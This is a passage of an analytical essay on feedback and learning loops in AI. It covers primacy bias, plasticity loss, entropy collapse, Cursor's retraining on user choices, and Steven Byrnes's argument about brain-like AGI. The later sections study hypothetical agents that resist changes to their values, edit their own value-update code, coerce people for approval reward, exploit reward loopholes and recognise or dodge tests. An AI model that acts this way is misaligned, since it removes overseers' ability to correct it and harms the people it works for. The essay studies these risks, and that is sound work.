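The theorems assume that the agent learns properly from whatever data it has, but neural networks do not always do so. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines agents that fit their earliest experiences so closely that they learn poorly from later ones. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot took 100 steps, and its network then trained on them 100,000 times. Normal training then resumed, but hundreds of thousands of new steps did not repair the damage.

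In another experiment, a fresh network learned well from data that a failing agent had collected, so the data had adequate coverage and the problem was in the old network. Periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experiences improved performance across a wide range of tasks, including some where standard methods against overfitting did not help. On a task without a noticeable primacy bias, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. The method therefore suits simulations better than self-driving cars, where even a temporary drop in performance would be dangerous.

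A network that keeps training can also lose its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. In one set-up, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units.

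Language models lose something else when they learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply early in training, and the gains in performance levelled off with it. They fitted the relation

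performance = b − a × e^H

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset (b is not the feedback strength here). With invented constants of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, performance is 33% at H = 1, 49% at H = 0.1 and at most 50% when no randomness remains. A model that always writes the same solution cannot discover a better one.

This ceiling applies to training runs that do nothing to preserve randomness. Cui and colleagues raised performance by restraining the updates that reduce entropy fastest, so the ceiling is not a fixed limit of the model. But randomness doesn't guarantee coverage, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still never try a different method.

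### A product that retrains on its users' choices

Most chatbots do not adjust their parameters during a conversation. A chatbot that recalls a user's name a week later has usually saved a note and reread it. Developers use data from users to train later versions, as with the ratings in the GPT-4o update.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described a much faster loop in September 2025. Its model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions to it, and uses them for the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours, and the system handled more than 400 million requests a day.

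Cursor illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, a suggestion earns 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25 on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when q is above 25%. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

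The reward also creates a coverage problem, because when the model shows nothing, nobody learns whether the programmer would have accepted the edit. A model that wrongly became cautious about one kind of edit would get less of the feedback it needs to correct the mistake, though some randomness in its choices would still provide a little. This follows from the form of the reward, but Cursor's figures do not show how much it matters in practice. They also do not distinguish between the model learning what programmers want and programmers getting used to the model.

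### Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, asks what would happen to the values of a much more capable agent that never stopped learning. He has in mind "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical general intelligence that would learn roughly as he thinks the human brain does. His argument has three main premises.

An innate reward function stays fixed. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that every human desire, even for justice, comes directly or indirectly from such signals. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* calls these two regions the Steering Subsystem. The rest of the brain, the Learning Subsystem, starts with random parameters and learns within a lifetime. In an AI, programmers would write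 the reward function.

The agent's learned values keep changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns about the world without gaining a new desire. They learn what to want when they try a new activity, enjoy it and so want to do it again. This second kind of learning makes the value function a better predictor of reward.

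The agent's choices determine which of these updates occur. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Unlike learners subject to the hot stove effect, he may be right about how rewarding cigarettes would be, and he avoids them because the reward would change what he wants. An AI might be able to control these updates more directly, such as by altering the code that updates its values.

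Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their values by default, because an agent with plans for the distant future will carry them out only if it still wants to. His example is a man partway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. If an AI behaves like this, its final values depend on which values it acquired first, which in turn depends on its training environment and perhaps on chance. An early error could then persist even though the reward function would otherwise have corrected it.

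Each premise is open to dispute. Byrnes calls the third a strong tendency rather than a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want. A commenter on his essay disputes the first, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than innate reward, and that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. If the commenter is right, new ideas can change an agent's values without any new reward, and avoiding an experience would do less to protect those values.

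### What carries over from the theory

No theorem covers Byrnes's agent, so we can only infer whether results on other loops apply to it. The results on coverage apply best, because they depend little on how the agent learns. If only smoking would trigger a particular update, an agent that never smokes will not receive it. For such an agent, Mandal and colleagues' condition can fail because no finite B satisfies it. Random trials are a less reliable remedy here, because an agent that understands their purpose might find ways around them.

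The results on outside signals apply only partly to these agents. A fixed reward function could correct learned values as Hardt's stable signal corrects predictions, but the agent may still be able to influence the reward even if the function's code is fixed. Byrnes notes that if human approval is part of the reward, the agent may get more reward by coercing people than by helping them.

Some learned reactions also produce the response they predict. Byrnes suggests that a person with a fear of spiders can become tense just thinking of one, and the brain then treats the tension as confirmation. In Hardt's notation, this resembles a loop with b = 1 and s = 0, where every level of fear is stable and even thousands of encounters with harmless spiders don't reduce it. If each encounter instead produced 95% of the expected fear, and the person fully updated on it, the fear would halve in about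 14 encounters. Byrnes doesn't make this comparison with Hardt, and it simplifies the psychology, but it fits his remark that such fears may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

Feedback strength is much harder to judge. Perkins and Precup's guarantee requires behaviour to change gradually with the estimates, but an agent that always carries out the best plan it can find will switch abruptly when another plan begins to look better. The guarantee then no longer applies, though the agent's values may still settle. No-regret methods allow abrupt changes, but Farina and Perdomo's version does not suit an agent that, like the lender, sees only the results of its own choices.

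Past choices can have lasting effects on both the agent's surroundings and the agent itself. This memory need not hinder learning. In an example from Tsiamis and colleagues, a quantity carries over a fixed share of its value from one step to the next, with random disturbances. Once there is enough data for their formula to apply, estimating the share to a given accuracy takes about a fifth as many observations when the share is 90% as when it is zero. The theories of stateful loops also allow memory if the influence of the past fades fast enough. An addiction that permanently changed what the agent wanted would break that condition, since one early experience could affect its choices just as strongly a thousand rounds later.

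### Whether reward and curiosity would correct the values

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes makes a strong case that innate reward overrides early learning in people. He thinks people usually keep learning throughout life, rather than learning in childhood and then getting stuck. Within the ordinary range of upbringings, he argues, parents have little lasting influence on adult personality, because adults try many ways of living as they move, change jobs and fall in love. This "shaking the jar" lets them find what suits their innate drives. He allows for exceptions such as accents and some childhood phobias.

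If this is right, path-dependence is weaker than the argument about AI implies. But the correction relies on variety that people do not fully control. A person cannot easily avoid every new colleague or turn off the part of the brain that learns from them, whereas an AI might be able to do both. Byrnes also cites the spread of mobile phones and the change in American attitudes to gay marriage, which show that adults' habits and opinions can change, but not that innate reward caused the change.

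A commenter on the same essay points out that even if a person could in principle get from any way of living to any other, the change might take more than a lifetime. In that case, a loop that would eventually correct its errors can look exactly like one that never will within that lifetime.

Adding a bonus for new information to the innate reward might supply the missing variety, because it would give the agent a reason to enter unfamiliar situations, much as optimism makes a learner return to options it has seldom tried. This should help when the agent merely lacks information. It works less well when the agent deliberately avoids an experience, because the agent can weigh the bonus against the goals it would lose. Suppose it values its current project at 100 points and expects a 10% chance that a new experience would end its interest in the project. The expected loss is 10 points, so a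 curiosity bonus of 5 points is too small to offset it.

A larger bonus would get the agent to try the experience, but it might also make the agent care more about novelty than about its work. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* lists curiosity among the innate drives that can make an AI less safe, because satisfying it is not what the designers ultimately want. Curiosity is also a poor guide to which experiences matter. An agent can keep finding novelty in mathematics without meeting the situation that would expose a fault in how it treats people.

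### Values that have stopped changing

An agent's values can stop changing because they match its reward, because it avoids whatever would change them, or because its network can no longer learn. A developer who watched only the size of the updates could not tell which of these was the cause. Copying the agent and placing the copy in situations the original avoids might help. If the copy's values changed sharply, the original's had been stable only because it avoided those situations. If they did not, the developer could train the copy on an unrelated task to see whether it could still learn. Nobody has tried this on an agent like the one Byrnes describes, and a capable agent might recognise the test.

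Even a perfect match with the reward function would not make an agent's values good. The function is code, and Byrnes expects it to contain loopholes. The more closely the agent's values fit the function, the more reason the agent has to exploit those loopholes. He therefore considers deliberately stopping some updates, leaving a gap in the agent's training as a safeguard.

He thinks human compassion may already work this way. In his account, people learn to recognise and care about others only while someone is physically present, so most people do not gradually learn to betray absent friends, even though they could often get away with it. If this learning continued at all times, every unpunished betrayal might weaken their compassion a little.

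But what a fixed value refers to can still change. Suppose programmers found the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI, made it the AI's strongest desire and prevented any further change to that desire. The concept itself would still change as the AI learned about the world. Byrnes fears that in a world altered by new technology, the AI could apply the concept in ways people would find badly mistaken, even though the desire was as strong as before.
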